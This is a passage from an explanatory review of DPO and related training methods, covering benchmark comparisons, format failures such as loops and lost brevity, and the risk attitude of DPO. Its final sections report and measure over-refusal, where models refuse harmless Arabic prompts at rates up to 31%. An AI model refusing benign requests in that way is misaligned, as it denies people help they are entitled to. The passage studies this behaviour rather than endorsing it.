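| DPO | 47.85 | 45.58 | 29.66 |
| RPO (DPO with an NLL term) | 45.30 | 45.65 | 29.49 |
| DPOP (DPO with a penalty if the preferred response becomes less likely) | 44.94 | 47.15 | 25.04 |
| KTO | 46.23 | 46.36 | 29.32 |
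| A*-PO (fits log-ratios to targets computed from the rewards) | 44.82 | 46.01 | 29.64 |
| Off-RL | 46.26 | 47.38 | 29.67 |
| Future Policy Approximation (FPA) | 51.77 | 49.39 | 30.86 |

DPO raised the first model's average by 9.1 points, second only to FPA, the method Oh and colleagues propose. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it gained 2.0 points, the least of any method, and on Llama it made no difference. DPO didn't lower any model's average, although some individual scores fell, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on altered versions of MATH problems, which fell from 39.8% to 38.1%.

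RPO and DPOP are meant to keep the probability of correct solutions from falling, but both did worse than DPO on Qwen3-4B-Base. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the published tuning results cover learning rate and β for DPO but only the strength of the added term for RPO and DPOP.

The learning rate had a larger effect than any change of method. On Qwen3-4B-Base, DPO reached 47.85% at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁵, it finished at 34.63%, which is 4.1 points below the untrained model. At 10⁻⁶, DPO had almost no effect. Someone who tried only the highest rate could have concluded that DPO damages mathematical reasoning, although the same loss and data produced a large gain at half that rate. Varying β between 0.05 and 0.3 changed the average by only about three points.

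FPA builds on Off-RL, which raises the probability of correct solutions and lowers that of incorrect ones. Off-RL weights each solution by its current length-adjusted probability, so it penalizes a wrong solution less as that solution becomes less likely. By then, steps that the wrong solution shares with correct ones may already have become less likely.

FPA weakens the push earlier by using a forecast of the probability instead. To make the forecast, it multiplies the change in each token's score since the reference model by a forecast strength and adds the result to the current score. If a score has fallen from 2 to 1 and the forecast strength is 2, the forecast score is 1 + 2 × (1 − 2) = −1. When Oh and colleagues applied the forecast only to wrong solutions, the average rose from Off-RL's 46.26% to 47.89%. Halving the penalty on wrong solutions instead lowered the average to 45.09%.

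Over three random seeds on Qwen3-4B-Base, DPO averaged 47.0% and FPA 50.9%, and the worst FPA run beat the best DPO run. Both methods used the same starting model and sampled solutions, so this is good evidence that a model can learn more from such data with another loss than with DPO, but it doesn't show that DPO makes the model worse.

The accuracy scores also depend on format, because the prompt required a set phrase before the final answer and the software searched for matching text. Qwen3-4B-Base had no earlier instruction training, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to present answers correctly. The published scores don't separate gains in formatting from gains in solving the problems.

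### Code: from total failure to steady gains

The worst result for DPO comes from an older comparison with PPO, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Code Llama models on competitive programming problems, where programs are checked with hidden tests. On the APPS dataset, they sampled five programs per problem for DPO and used the tests to label them. If all five failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. For PPO, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

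The table shows the percentage of APPS problems solved by at least one of five programs, at introductory, interview and competition level.

| Code Llama | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 / 7.8 / 2.8 | 20.9 / 3.4 / 1.3 | 29.4 / 7.6 / 2.4 |
| 13B | 33.7 / 8.7 / 3.6 | 33.0 / 8.0 / 2.8 | 36.4 / 11.5 / 4.6 |
| 34B | 38.6 / 10.1 / 3.9 | 34.2 / 9.3 / 3.7 | 44.4 / 18.0 / 9.1 |

DPO did worse than SFT at every model size and difficulty level. On CodeContests, a harder dataset, the 34B model's pass rate was 15.2% after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and 0% after one epoch of DPO. The DPO model wrote what Xu and colleagues call "meaningless code snippets".

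The CodeContests pairs came from the dataset, not from the model, so the squeezing effect may have contributed. It can't be the only cause, though, since an iterative version of DPO that used newly sampled responses still scored only 3.2%.

PPO needed careful tuning as well. Before Xu and colleagues adjusted it, PPO lowered the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, while DPO scored 34.2%. Normalising advantages (how much better an output did than expected), using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model raised PPO's score to 44.4%. They developed this PPO recipe partly on these coding tasks, but their experiments on improving DPO used a chat safety dataset.

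More recent results on code look very different. Oh and colleagues trained two models on problems from APPS and another dataset, using only programs the models had written, and tested them on three other benchmarks. DPO raised the average pass rate of Qwen3-4B-Base from 32.0% to 40.3% and that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 23.3% to 26.1%. The Qwen3-4B-Base score varied by less than 0.2 points across three seeds. FPA scored 1.3 points higher than DPO on each model.

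These models, preference pairs and settings all differ from those Xu and colleagues used, so comparing the results doesn't show what went wrong in 2024. The newer results do show that DPO doesn't inevitably ruin code generation.

### DPO and reinforcement learning with a checker

Since then, RLVR has become the usual way to train on such tasks. *G3PO* describes a general shift from rewards based on human preferences to rewards from ground-truth checks. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach prominent.

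In GRPO, for example, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight, and a checker scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1 and each incorrect one about −1. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, and the updated model writes a new group.

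This matters for format drift because if a model starts to omit a bracket or repeat a word, those outputs appear in the next group, fail the check and lose probability. Ordinary DPO keeps using the same pairs, so its data doesn't penalise new kinds of broken output. Repeated rounds of DPO on fresh samples, as in ExCoT, recover some of this feedback. Neither method learns from a problem where the sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

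The available 2026 comparison of RLVR with DPO is indirect. Oh and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-4B-Base model on the same MATH problems with GRPO and DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, but plotted the results against FPA, not DPO. FPA reached 73% on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, in about three hours, including data generation. DAPO took about 17 hours on the same two processors to reach a similar level. DPO averaged 68.3% on MATH500 over three seeds, about five points lower. This suggests that RLVR can do better than DPO here with more compute, but the evidence comes from one small model and one type of task.

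Oh and colleagues describe RLVR as unstable and prone to collapsing rewards, and *G3PO* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether it expands a model's ability to reason. A failure after DPO is therefore not by itself a reason to think that reinforcement learning would have avoided it.

### What a checker misses

Automatic checks are more consistent than human ratings, but they can still be wrong. An incorrect query can return the right result by luck, particularly on a small database. Spider's databases average about 2,000 rows, compared with 549,000 in BIRD. On Spider, DeepSeek-Coder with chain of thought scored 82.1% after DPO when the researchers checked results on one database, but 80.3% when a query had to pass on several. They had only the single-database check when they built their Spider training pairs, so some preferred queries were probably wrong.

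The opposite error could occur on BIRD. The researchers ran many queries at once to save time, so some correct queries may have timed out and ended up as rejected responses, which DPO would then train the model to avoid.

A pass rate is also weak evidence of why outputs fail. Reporting how many outputs run or parse, as Zhai and colleagues did, at least separates bad format from bad answers. Oh and colleagues also kept the data fixed while changing the loss. The ten-model SQL experiment changed the SFT data and the preference pairs together. Its results don't include separate log-probabilities for preferred and rejected queries, so they can't show whether the correct queries lost probability when Qwen2.5 7B began to write broken ones.

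## What model builders report about output format after DPO

Teams that build models for release have a practical reason to track format separately from accuracy, because a model that never stops writing is hard to use. Some of their technical reports describe formats that got worse during DPO, and others say that DPO fixed format problems.

### Repeated endings and abrupt stops in Llama 3

The best-known report is Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes six rounds of training after pretraining, each with SFT followed by DPO at a β of 0.1. Llama 3's chat format uses special header tokens to mark each message's source and destination, and termination tokens to mark where the model should stop. When these tokens counted towards the DPO loss, Meta's team saw some outputs repeat text at the end and others stop abruptly.

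The team masked the special tokens in both responses, leaving them out of the loss calculation. It also added an NLL term with a weight of 0.2 to preserve the format and keep preferred responses from becoming less likely.

Meta hypothesizes that the faults come from tokens that appear in both responses, because DPO then trains the model to make the same token both more and less likely. This can't apply to a header at the start of both responses, since a shared opening cancels in the loss. The hypothesis could apply to headers only in the middle of a response, for example when the model calls a search tool and then writes a second message. The conflict does occur for termination tokens, because they come after the two responses have diverged.

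However, the model stops too late in one fault and too early in the other. A conflict between two pushes could cause either, depending on which is stronger in a given context, so the hypothesis fits both faults but doesn't predict when each should occur.

Meta reports no tests with either change removed and no figures for how often the faults occurred. The learning rate is another possible cause. Meta used 10⁻⁵, and in tests by Oh and colleagues, DPO at that rate made a small Qwen model worse at mathematics. Learning rates don't transfer reliably between models of such different sizes, but Meta's account doesn't rule out this explanation.

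Masking can also remove the most useful token in a pair. If a rejected response is bad because it never stops, that token is the termination token in the preferred response.

Despite these faults, Meta preferred DPO to PPO. It found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. Meta reports no scores for that comparison.

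Other developers have copied the recipe. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) covers a family of models trained on Chinese and English text. Its developers masked the termination tokens and added an NLL term with a weight of 0.2, as Meta did, and gave the same explanation. They call the NLL term crucial for performance but present no ablation with that claim. Their learning rate was a twentieth of Meta's, and all their rejected responses came from their own models. A second team therefore found the recipe workable under gentler conditions, but this doesn't show that either measure was necessary.

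### Restored reasoning and lost brevity in CantoneseLLM v2

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for each stage of training. The team adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, to reason and answer in Cantonese. They first trained the base models on Cantonese and Hong Kong text, then added the difference between Qwen's chat and base weights to produce "merged" models that could follow instructions. The merged models then went through SFT, DPO and RLVR.

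| Measure | Merged | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score, 8B | 69.5 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 62.8 |
| Average benchmark score, 30B | 74.4 | 61.9 | 64.2 | 73.2 |
| Responses that hit the length limit, 30B | – | 24.9% | 12.5% | – |
| Answers consisting of a bare letter | 99% | 70% | 10% | – |

The format problems began with SFT and differed between the two models. For the 8B model, the team had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the training examples so that the model could also answer without it. The model learned to open the reasoning block and close it immediately. When the team sampled four responses to each of 60,850 prompts, 64.5% of the responses contained no reasoning. The 30B model usually did reason, but on a quarter of benchmark questions it kept reasoning after it had reached an answer, cycling through phrases such as "but wait" until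 it hit the limit of 16,384 tokens.

The team then ran one epoch of DPO at a β of 0.1, with no NLL term. The two SFT models generated all the responses, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them. In 88% of the 8B model's pairs, only one of the two responses had a reasoning block.

This worked on the fault it targeted. Before DPO, the 8B model left the reasoning block empty on six of eight test prompts, and afterward it wrote reasoning on all eight. Eight prompts is a very small sample, but the model's score also rose in all five benchmark categories, which is consistent with the fault having been fixed.

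DPO halved the share of the 30B model's responses that hit the length limit. Although the target language was Cantonese, most of that improvement came from MMLU, an English multiple-choice test, where the share fell from 33.7% to 7.9%. If MMLU supplied its usual 14,042 of the benchmark's 31,126 questions, the share on the rest fell only from about 18% to 16%. Scores also rose by 15.9 points on MMLU, but changed by between −2.3 and +0.5 points in the other four categories.

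The model also became wordier. The benchmark's system prompt told it to return only the letter of its answer, but the share of answers that did so fell from 99% for the merged model to 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO. Cheng and colleagues don't name the model behind these figures, but it is probably the 30B model, which they use as their example.

The benchmark score understates how often the model failed to follow the format instruction, because many answers in the wrong format still counted as correct. In the example, a set of 84 questions on Hong Kong law, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 77.4%, a drop of ten questions. Twenty-nine responses didn't begin with a letter, but only 19 answers counted as wrong, so at least ten of those 29 must have counted as correct.

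Cheng and colleagues blame their own rules for choosing pairs. A preferred response had to have a longer final answer than the rejected one, and the selection score rewarded length and completeness but not following instructions. For the 30B model, preferred answers averaged 1,861 tokens and rejected ones 880. Another gap in their setup is consistent with this explanation. The scoring model was given only the user's last message, not the system prompt, so its scores couldn't reflect whether a response followed a format instruction in the system prompt, which is where the benchmark puts its instruction.

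The training logs support this account. On average, preferred responses became more likely during DPO in both models, and rejected responses also became more likely in the 30B model. Likelihood displacement therefore can't explain the lost format. The model learned to write long answers because they were preferred in the training pairs, so the problem lies more in the data than in the DPO loss. But the team never ran DPO without the length rule, and SFT had already caused a drop of 29 percentage points before preference training.

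RLVR then trained the model in the opposite direction. A program scored each output and gave zero to any with a missing or empty reasoning block. Part of the reward favoured brevity, with full credit when the text between the reasoning and the answer was 30–500 characters long and 40% credit when it was over 1,000. The tasks included following checkable instructions and producing structured data such as JSON.

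After RLVR, the 30B model's average was within 1.2 points of the merged model's, while the 8B model remained 6.7 points short. Cheng and colleagues don't report the share of bare-letter answers after RLVR. They warn that formatting errors still lower the RLVR scores by an unknown amount, so the format had probably only partly recovered. The successful RLVR runs took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 129 for DPO.

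### Less repetition but worse arithmetic in a byte-level model

In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) report a repair that damaged something else. They converted Qwen3.8-27B into a model that writes one byte at a time rather than one word or word piece at a time. A Chinese character takes three bytes, so the model must make many more correct choices to write the same text. After the conversion, 46% of its answers repeated a sequence of eight units, compared with 6% for a commercial model on the same questions.

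To reduce the repetition, the team first fine-tuned the model on examples that followed a style guide, then sampled 61,600 responses from it. A response counted as bad if it hit the length limit or repeated itself too much, and 11.9% did. The team paired clean responses with bad ones and trained on this loss:

r(y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) / |y|

loss = −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) − γ ) − α log π(y_w|x) / |y_w|

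Here |y| is the length of a response in bytes, and the settings were β = 2, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.2. Unlike plain DPO, this loss divides each log-ratio by the response's length, uses the constant γ to require a wider margin, and adds a final NLL term.

Dividing by length matters a great deal here because the median preferred response was 634 bytes long and the median rejected one was 4,918. At those lengths, each byte of the preferred response has almost eight times the weight of a byte in the rejected one. Plain DPO would weight all bytes equally, so the long, repetitive responses would supply most of the signal.

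The first run used 4,460 pairs and lasted 140 steps. Bad samples fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems also fell, from 97.7% to 80.7%. The average output grew from 1,198 tokens to 3,681, even though the preferred response was the shorter one in 99% of pairs. Answers that ran on without finishing would explain both the lower accuracy and the longer outputs. If so, part of the lost accuracy is a format failure rather than worse arithmetic.

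In the second attempt, the team fine-tuned the model on clean samples before DPO, using the shortest correct solution for logic problems. After DPO, GSM8K accuracy was 92.7%. The model still solved 15 fewer problems than it had at the start, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of the 300 test problems.

Zhang and colleagues credit the extra fine-tuning for the better result, but the second run also used different pairs, and more of them (7,004, over 219 steps). Less DPO can't explain the improvement, because the second run had more of it. The first run shows that an NLL term doesn't always prevent damage. The term's weight was nominally the same as Llama 3's, though the division by length makes the two hard to compare. Tests that isolate the NLL term are a better guide to its effect.

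A third round cut bad samples to 0.2%, largely by removing the reasoning. Of 252 answers with a reasoning block, 211 had fewer than 60 characters in it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to choosing the shortest clean response as the preferred one, which favoured responses with hardly any reasoning. The CantoneseLLM v2 team made the opposite mistake by preferring longer answers, and their model wouldn't answer with just a letter.

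Zhang and colleagues later changed the rule so that the reasoning in a preferred response had to be at least a quarter as long as the reasoning in the rejected one and in the same language. The two responses also had to be as close as possible in total length. The researchers wanted pairs with "no systematic difference other than the defect itself".

The number of pairs matters too. A run with only 218 pairs made repetition worse, and the resulting model ranked 37.5% of pairs correctly. Nobody can examine these models further, because the team deleted the weights and kept only the logs.

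### DPO as a way to repair format

Other builders have used DPO to correct format faults without reporting such losses. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes Ling, a family of Chinese and English models. During repeated rounds of DPO, the developers noticed that responses were poorly organised and didn't follow formatting instructions well. They added another DPO stage for format alone, using pairs of responses with identical reasoning but different formatting.

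They masked everything except the format-related parts of each response from the DPO loss. Suppose both responses use the same working to reach the answer 12, but only the preferred one puts it in the required box. The working before the box cancels in the loss even without masking. Masking also removes any shared text after the box, so DPO doesn't make good reasoning less likely just because it appears in the rejected response.

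This is compatible with Meta's masking, although it does the reverse. Meta masked format tokens that appear in both responses and so do little to show which is better, while Ling's developers kept the format tokens that differ, since the pair is meant to teach that difference.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Format-only DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 64.78 | 65.76 | 67.67 |
| CMATH | 94.72 | 95.26 | 95.63 |
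| MATH | 78.98 | 80.16 | 80.62 |
| Chinese middle school 2024 | 59.41 | 70.30 | 73.27 |
| GaoKao | 51.65 | 57.14 | 63.74 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.30 | 43.41 | 44.89 |
| Minerva Math | 40.81 | 40.07 | 41.18 |

All seven scores rose after the format stage. The largest gain, 6.6 points, was on GaoKao, a test based on China's university entrance examination. However, the three GaoKao scores are consistent with a set of 91 questions, so that gain may be only six more correct answers. The scores measure accuracy, not format errors, but a stage that trains only on formatting is unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics, so better formatting probably explains the gains.

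Between SFT and DPO, scores rose on five benchmarks and fell by less than a point on the other two, so the table doesn't show that the earlier DPO rounds caused the format problem. The problem may have been there since SFT.

In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) used DPO to try to reduce repetition in two models, with 7 billion and 29 billion parameters. They searched an archive of their models' responses for repeated passages, such as the same 20 characters seven times or more, and for cycles, in which a model repeats text until it reaches its length limit. They then made about 40,000 pairs by matching these responses with normal ones to the same requests.

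They then kept only pairs whose responses the model being trained could plausibly have written. They calculated each response's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, and discarded a pair if either response exceeded the 95th percentile for the model's own outputs. About 7,000 pairs remained for the smaller model and 6,000 for the larger.

On requests known to provoke repetition, the results were as follows.

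| Model | Cycles: SFT → DPO | Repetitions: SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.19% → 0.42% | 11.7% → 3.55% |
| 29B | 9.41% → 2.42% | 20.43% → 8.71% |

The standard DPO loss produced these large falls in repetition. But Kutalev and Markoff chose their training settings by checking that scores on GSM8K, the coding test HumanEval and other benchmarks hadn't dropped, so a setting that reduced repetition but damaged arithmetic, as in the byte-level model, would not appear in their results. Their work shows that DPO can reduce repetition without obvious harm at some settings, but not that most settings are safe.

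The closest match to a near-deterministic task is in *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to copy the text of scanned pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese, into a strict JSON structure with separate fields for the header, margin, footer and main text. Such models sometimes repeat a word or phrase until they hit the length limit. After SFT, the team applied DPO with its original loss and used these repetitive outputs as rejected responses wherever possible.

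Each scanned page had five candidates, four written by models and one reference transcription. Another model scored them for completeness, accuracy, formatting and adherence to the JSON structure. Filtering left 49,170 preference pairs. The benchmark had 496 pages, so the published loop rates can be converted to page counts.

| Model | Pages with loops: SFT → DPO | Quality score: SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
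| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 → 2 | 0.928 → 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 → 1 | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 → 5 | 0.904 → 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 → 7 | 0.819 → 0.793 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80 → 20 | 0.640 → 0.654 |

Loops became rarer in all five models. The counts are small in most rows, and the paper's headline reduction of 87.6% is a fall from eight pages to one. Gemma's fall from 80 to 20 is much less likely to be due to chance.

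The quality score averages two measures of how closely the output matches the true text. It barely changed in three models and rose by 0.014 in Gemma, but it fell by 0.026 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The abstract's statement that DPO preserves or improves quality is wrong for that one of the five models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped less but copied less accurately, which is a milder version of the trade-off in the byte-level model.

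The results may also be slightly too favorable. Cardoso and colleagues write that they kept the benchmark out of model selection, but also that they chose the DPO settings partly by "benchmark performance". The loop rate doesn't count other format faults, such as invalid JSON.

Masking the termination token, as Meta did, would probably have weakened the signal in these pairs.

### How often formats fail without DPO

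Models also break formats after SFT alone, so DPO may not have caused a fault found in a DPO-trained model. In CantoneseLLM v2, SFT produced both the empty reasoning blocks and the ones that never ended. Among the page-copying models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped on three pages before Cardoso and colleagues trained it and on 16 after SFT. Gemma 3 4B looped on 34% of pages before training and on 52% after a form of SFT that trains only a small set of added parameters. A builder who measured format only at the end of training could have blamed DPO for these faults.

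Merely asking a model to use a particular format can also lower its accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave ten models the same competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science problems and logic puzzles with and without a request to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX.

The request lowered average accuracy in all six models with downloadable weights, by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Of 144 comparisons in these models, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and four showed a significant gain. Three recent closed models gained 1.2 to 2.5 points on average, while an older one, GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2.

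Broken formats don't account for these losses, because when software couldn't read a structured answer, Lee and colleagues searched the text for it, and for mathematics they had another model judge whether the answer was right. The losses seem to come from reasoning and formatting at the same time, since most of the loss disappeared when a model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second step.

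If a builder tests the SFT model with free-form answers and the DPO model with answers in JSON, a drop of several points could come entirely from the request for JSON.

All ten models in the study are finished products, and three of the six downloadable ones belong to the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 families, which had DPO training, so the study isn't a clean baseline for DPO. Those three lost 0.9, 3.5 and 3.4 points. The other three, two Qwen3 models and Nemotron 3 Nano, lost 5.8, 6.6 and 4.9. Because the models differ in many other ways, these results don't show that DPO helps with formats, but they don't support the idea that DPO-trained models perform worse with them either.

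Lee and colleagues also tested grammar-constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the required structure. This prevents format drift in a structure such as JSON regardless of how the model was trained, provided that the output finishes before the length limit. But in five of the six downloadable models, average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.2 points lower with the constraint than with the request alone.

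### What a single training run can show

Most of these reports describe one run per model. Cheng and colleagues say that, apart from debugging, they ran each stage after the merge only once per model size because they lacked the computing time for more. The share of responses that hit the length limit fell from 24.9% to 12.5%, and with 31,126 responses, that fall isn't due to chance in which questions the team asked. But a second run with another random seed might have given a different figure, and it isn't known how much the figure varies between runs.

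Comparing a model before and after a single DPO run can't separate the effect of the DPO loss from the effects of the preference pairs and the training settings. Comparing results from different builders doesn't solve this, because they changed several things at once.

| Model | Learning rate | β | NLL weight | Tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 0.2 | Header and termination |
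| TeleChat2 family | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 0.2 | Termination |
| CantoneseLLM v2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | None | None reported |
| Byte-level model | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2, divided by length | 0.2, divided by length | None reported |

Single runs are better at refuting a general claim than at supporting one. DPO made loops rarer in all five page-copying models and both of Kutalev and Markoff's, so it doesn't damage every exact format. A single failure is weaker evidence that DPO itself is at fault, because a poor set of pairs can cause the same failure under any loss that learns from them. For example, almost any method that learned from the pairs behind the bare-letter result would have learned to write longer answers.

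Of the reported cases, Llama 3's failures are the most plausibly caused by the DPO loss itself, because Meta's explanation depends on how the loss treats tokens that both responses contain. This case also has the least published evidence. A direct test of the explanation would be to train two models on the same pairs, one with the termination tokens masked and one without, and count how often each repeats itself or stops early.

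The equivalent test for CantoneseLLM v2 would be to repeat DPO on pairs whose answers are similar in length and count the bare letters again. Outsiders would struggle to run it because the team released the merged and final models but not the SFT checkpoints that DPO started from.

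## Whether DPO makes models too cautious

The complaint that DPO makes models risk-averse can be about the training objective or the model's behaviour. Published analyses of how the objective values uncertain rewards variously describe DPO as risk-neutral, mildly risk-seeking or not cautious enough. Results on refusals, hedging and narrow outputs also vary. The same DPO training made one model refuse more harmless requests and others refuse fewer.

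### Two options and three attitudes to risk

Suppose a model can choose between an option that always pays 5 and a bet with equal chances of paying 10 or 0. Both pay 5 on average, so they are worth the same under a risk-neutral objective. A risk-averse objective ranks the sure 5 higher. For example, if the objective is to maximise the average square root of the payoff, the bet is worth the same as a sure 2.5. A risk-seeking objective, such as maximising the average square of the payoff, ranks the bet higher, making it worth the same as a sure payoff of about 7.1.

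DPO uses only which option won each comparison. Suppose each preference pair compares a sure payoff of 5 with one random outcome of a bet, the higher payoff is preferred, and the reference model assigns both options equal probability.

| Bet | Average payoff | Share of comparisons the bet wins | Risk-neutral choice | DPO's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 0, equally likely | 5 | 50% | Either | Either |
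| 10 nine times in ten, otherwise −50 | 4 | 90% | Sure 5 | Bet |
| 100 one time in ten, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10% | Bet | Sure 5 |

DPO trains a model to take bets with a small chance of disaster and to avoid bets with a small chance of a large gain. The first tendency looks reckless and the second looks timid, so neither label describes DPO in general.

The result also depends on what the judge sees. If the judge knows the odds and compares the options themselves, the labels will reflect the judge's own attitude to risk. If that judge always prefers the sure 5 to the even bet, DPO will train a cautious model, as would any other method that learned from the same labels.

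### What the formal analyses assume

De Vries and colleagues base their risk-offset formula on similar comparisons, but use rewards that follow a bell curve instead of bets. They call DPO's attitude to risk "bounded" because noise can move a response's value towards the pool's average but never past it.

Weighting responses by e^r, where r is the reward, has no such limit. It adds half the squared spread to a response's value, so a spread of 4 adds 8 regardless of the average. GRPO is risk-neutral in this analysis because it subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves value linear in reward. The proof does not cover GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation.

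The formula describes only where training settles. It gives the same offset for DPO and for one version of the method that de Vries and colleagues propose, yet in their experiment noise pulled DPO off the best option sooner. They attribute the difference to DPO's more aggressive updates. They also accept that DPO is less suited to tasks with a lot of noise that more data can't remove.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO and RLHF both lack pessimism because they treat estimated rewards as exact. In their example, one response has a slightly higher estimated reward than another, but its estimate is much less certain. They write that DPO and RLHF would choose the uncertain response.

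That example overstates the problem, because the KL penalty limits how much a small difference in estimates changes the policy. If the estimates differ by 0.01 and β is 0.1, the odds of the uncertain response rise by only about 10%. Unequal amounts of evidence provide a stronger example. Suppose response A beat response C in their only comparison, while response B beat C in 900 of 1,000 comparisons. The best margin for B over C is ln 9, about 2.2, but the best margin for A over C is unlimited. At the optimum, DPO therefore favours A, the response with less evidence behind it.

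Barla and colleagues respond by training several models on separate parts of the data and giving a response a high probability only when all the models support it. Their guarantee assumes a finite list of prompts and responses, and judges whose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards. The method adds caution that DPO lacks, but the theory does not cover refusals.

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* uses "risk" to mean something else again, the risk that the model drifts too far from its reference and loses abilities. It calls DPO risk-neutral and proposes Ra-DPO, which changes the loss to

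loss = −log σ( margin − β D(y_l) + β D(y_w) )

D measures how far the trained model drifts from the reference model over a response. At each token position, it compares the probabilities the two models give to every possible next token, then adds up the results across positions. A plain average at each position would give a KL divergence. Ra-DPO instead uses a risk measure such as conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst part of a distribution, so a few large changes count for more.

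Although the method is meant to limit drift, increasing D(y_w) lowers this loss, which encourages more drift along the preferred response. Reducing D(y_l) also lowers the loss, as intended. The second version of Ra-DPO removes the incentive to increase D(y_w) by treating it as a constant when calculating the gradient.

In the main tests of drift, models trained with Ra-DPO mostly drifted less than models trained with TDPO, a related token-level method, and ranked responses with similar or better accuracy. On AlpacaEval, a set of chat instructions, the two versions of Ra-DPO won 53.5% and 52.1% of comparisons with a 12-billion-parameter Pythia chat model, and DPO won 51.1%. Each score has a stated uncertainty of nearly two points, which could account for the gaps. After a correction for response length, the scores were 53.9% and 55.7% for Ra-DPO and 44.7% for DPO, whose responses tended to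 be longer. Ra-DPO may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content, according to the paper.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that a response half of users love and half hate can have the same average score as one everyone finds acceptable. They replace the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and report better safety scores with no significant loss in preference win rate. Their main method builds on IPO, though they say the same change would work for DPO.

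These analyses disagree about DPO's attitude to risk partly because they examine different things. DPO looks risk-neutral when judged by the RLHF objective behind it, which maximises an average, and mildly risk-seeking or risk-averse when judged by comparisons of noisy rewards. A formal attitude to risk could cause refusals only if refusing had a lower but steadier reward than answering and the loss favoured steadier rewards, but the DPO loss has no term that does so.

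### False refusals in Arabic and Hausa

The largest set of refusal measurements comes from Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*. They tested models on 10,823 benign and 1,254 harmful human-written Arabic prompts. They first trained the models with SFT, using refusals for 5% of the examples for the four models below. They then ran DPO for one epoch at a β of 0.1 on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign prompts. The preferred response was a refusal over a harmful answer for harmful prompts, and a helpful answer over a refusal for benign ones.

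| Model | Benign prompts refused: original → SFT → DPO | Harmful prompts refused: original → SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% → 16.5% → 16.3% | 86.2% → 92.3% → 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% → 22.0% → 31.3% | 79.6% → 92.8% → 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% → 22.6% → 17.9% | 71.1% → 92.8% → 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% → 18.6% → 13.7% | 69.9% → 92.4% → 89.5% |

DPO lowered the false refusal rate of both Qwen models by almost five percentage points and hardly changed ALLaM's, but it raised Llama's by 9.3 points. That rise is about 1,000 extra refusals, far too many to come from the choice of test prompts. All four models were trained with the same loss, DPO settings and preference data, so the direction of the change must depend on something else, such as the starting model or chance in a training run, since each DPO result comes from one random seed.

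Zbib and colleagues also tried a version in which the benign pairs contained two helpful answers and no refusals. If pairs that reject a refusal taught the models to answer harmless requests, this version should have produced more false refusals. In three of the models, the false refusal rates differed by about a percentage point or less. Llama refused 28.3% of benign prompts with this version and 31.3% when the pairs rejected refusals. One possible reason is that the benign training prompts came from a general collection, while the difficult test prompts are harmless requests that share words with harmful ones.

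Training was also fragile. In another Llama run with two helpful answers per benign pair, the model refused 74.8% of benign prompts, compared with 29.5% in a run that differed only in the order of examples in the training file. The software may have reshuffled the examples anyway. The model that refused more benign prompts also refused fewer harmful ones (89.3% against 94.9%), so it had not simply become more cautious. A fifth model, Fanar, refused 30.1% of benign prompts after DPO, compared with 14.0% for its selected SFT version, though DPO may not have started from that version.

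The refusal rates in the table come from another language model's labels, which matched human labels 88.7% of the time. In a balanced sample, the refusal rate on benign prompts was 16.7% by the model's labels and 23.3% by human labels. The true rates may therefore be higher than the table suggests, but this error is unlikely to explain why the models moved in opposite directions.

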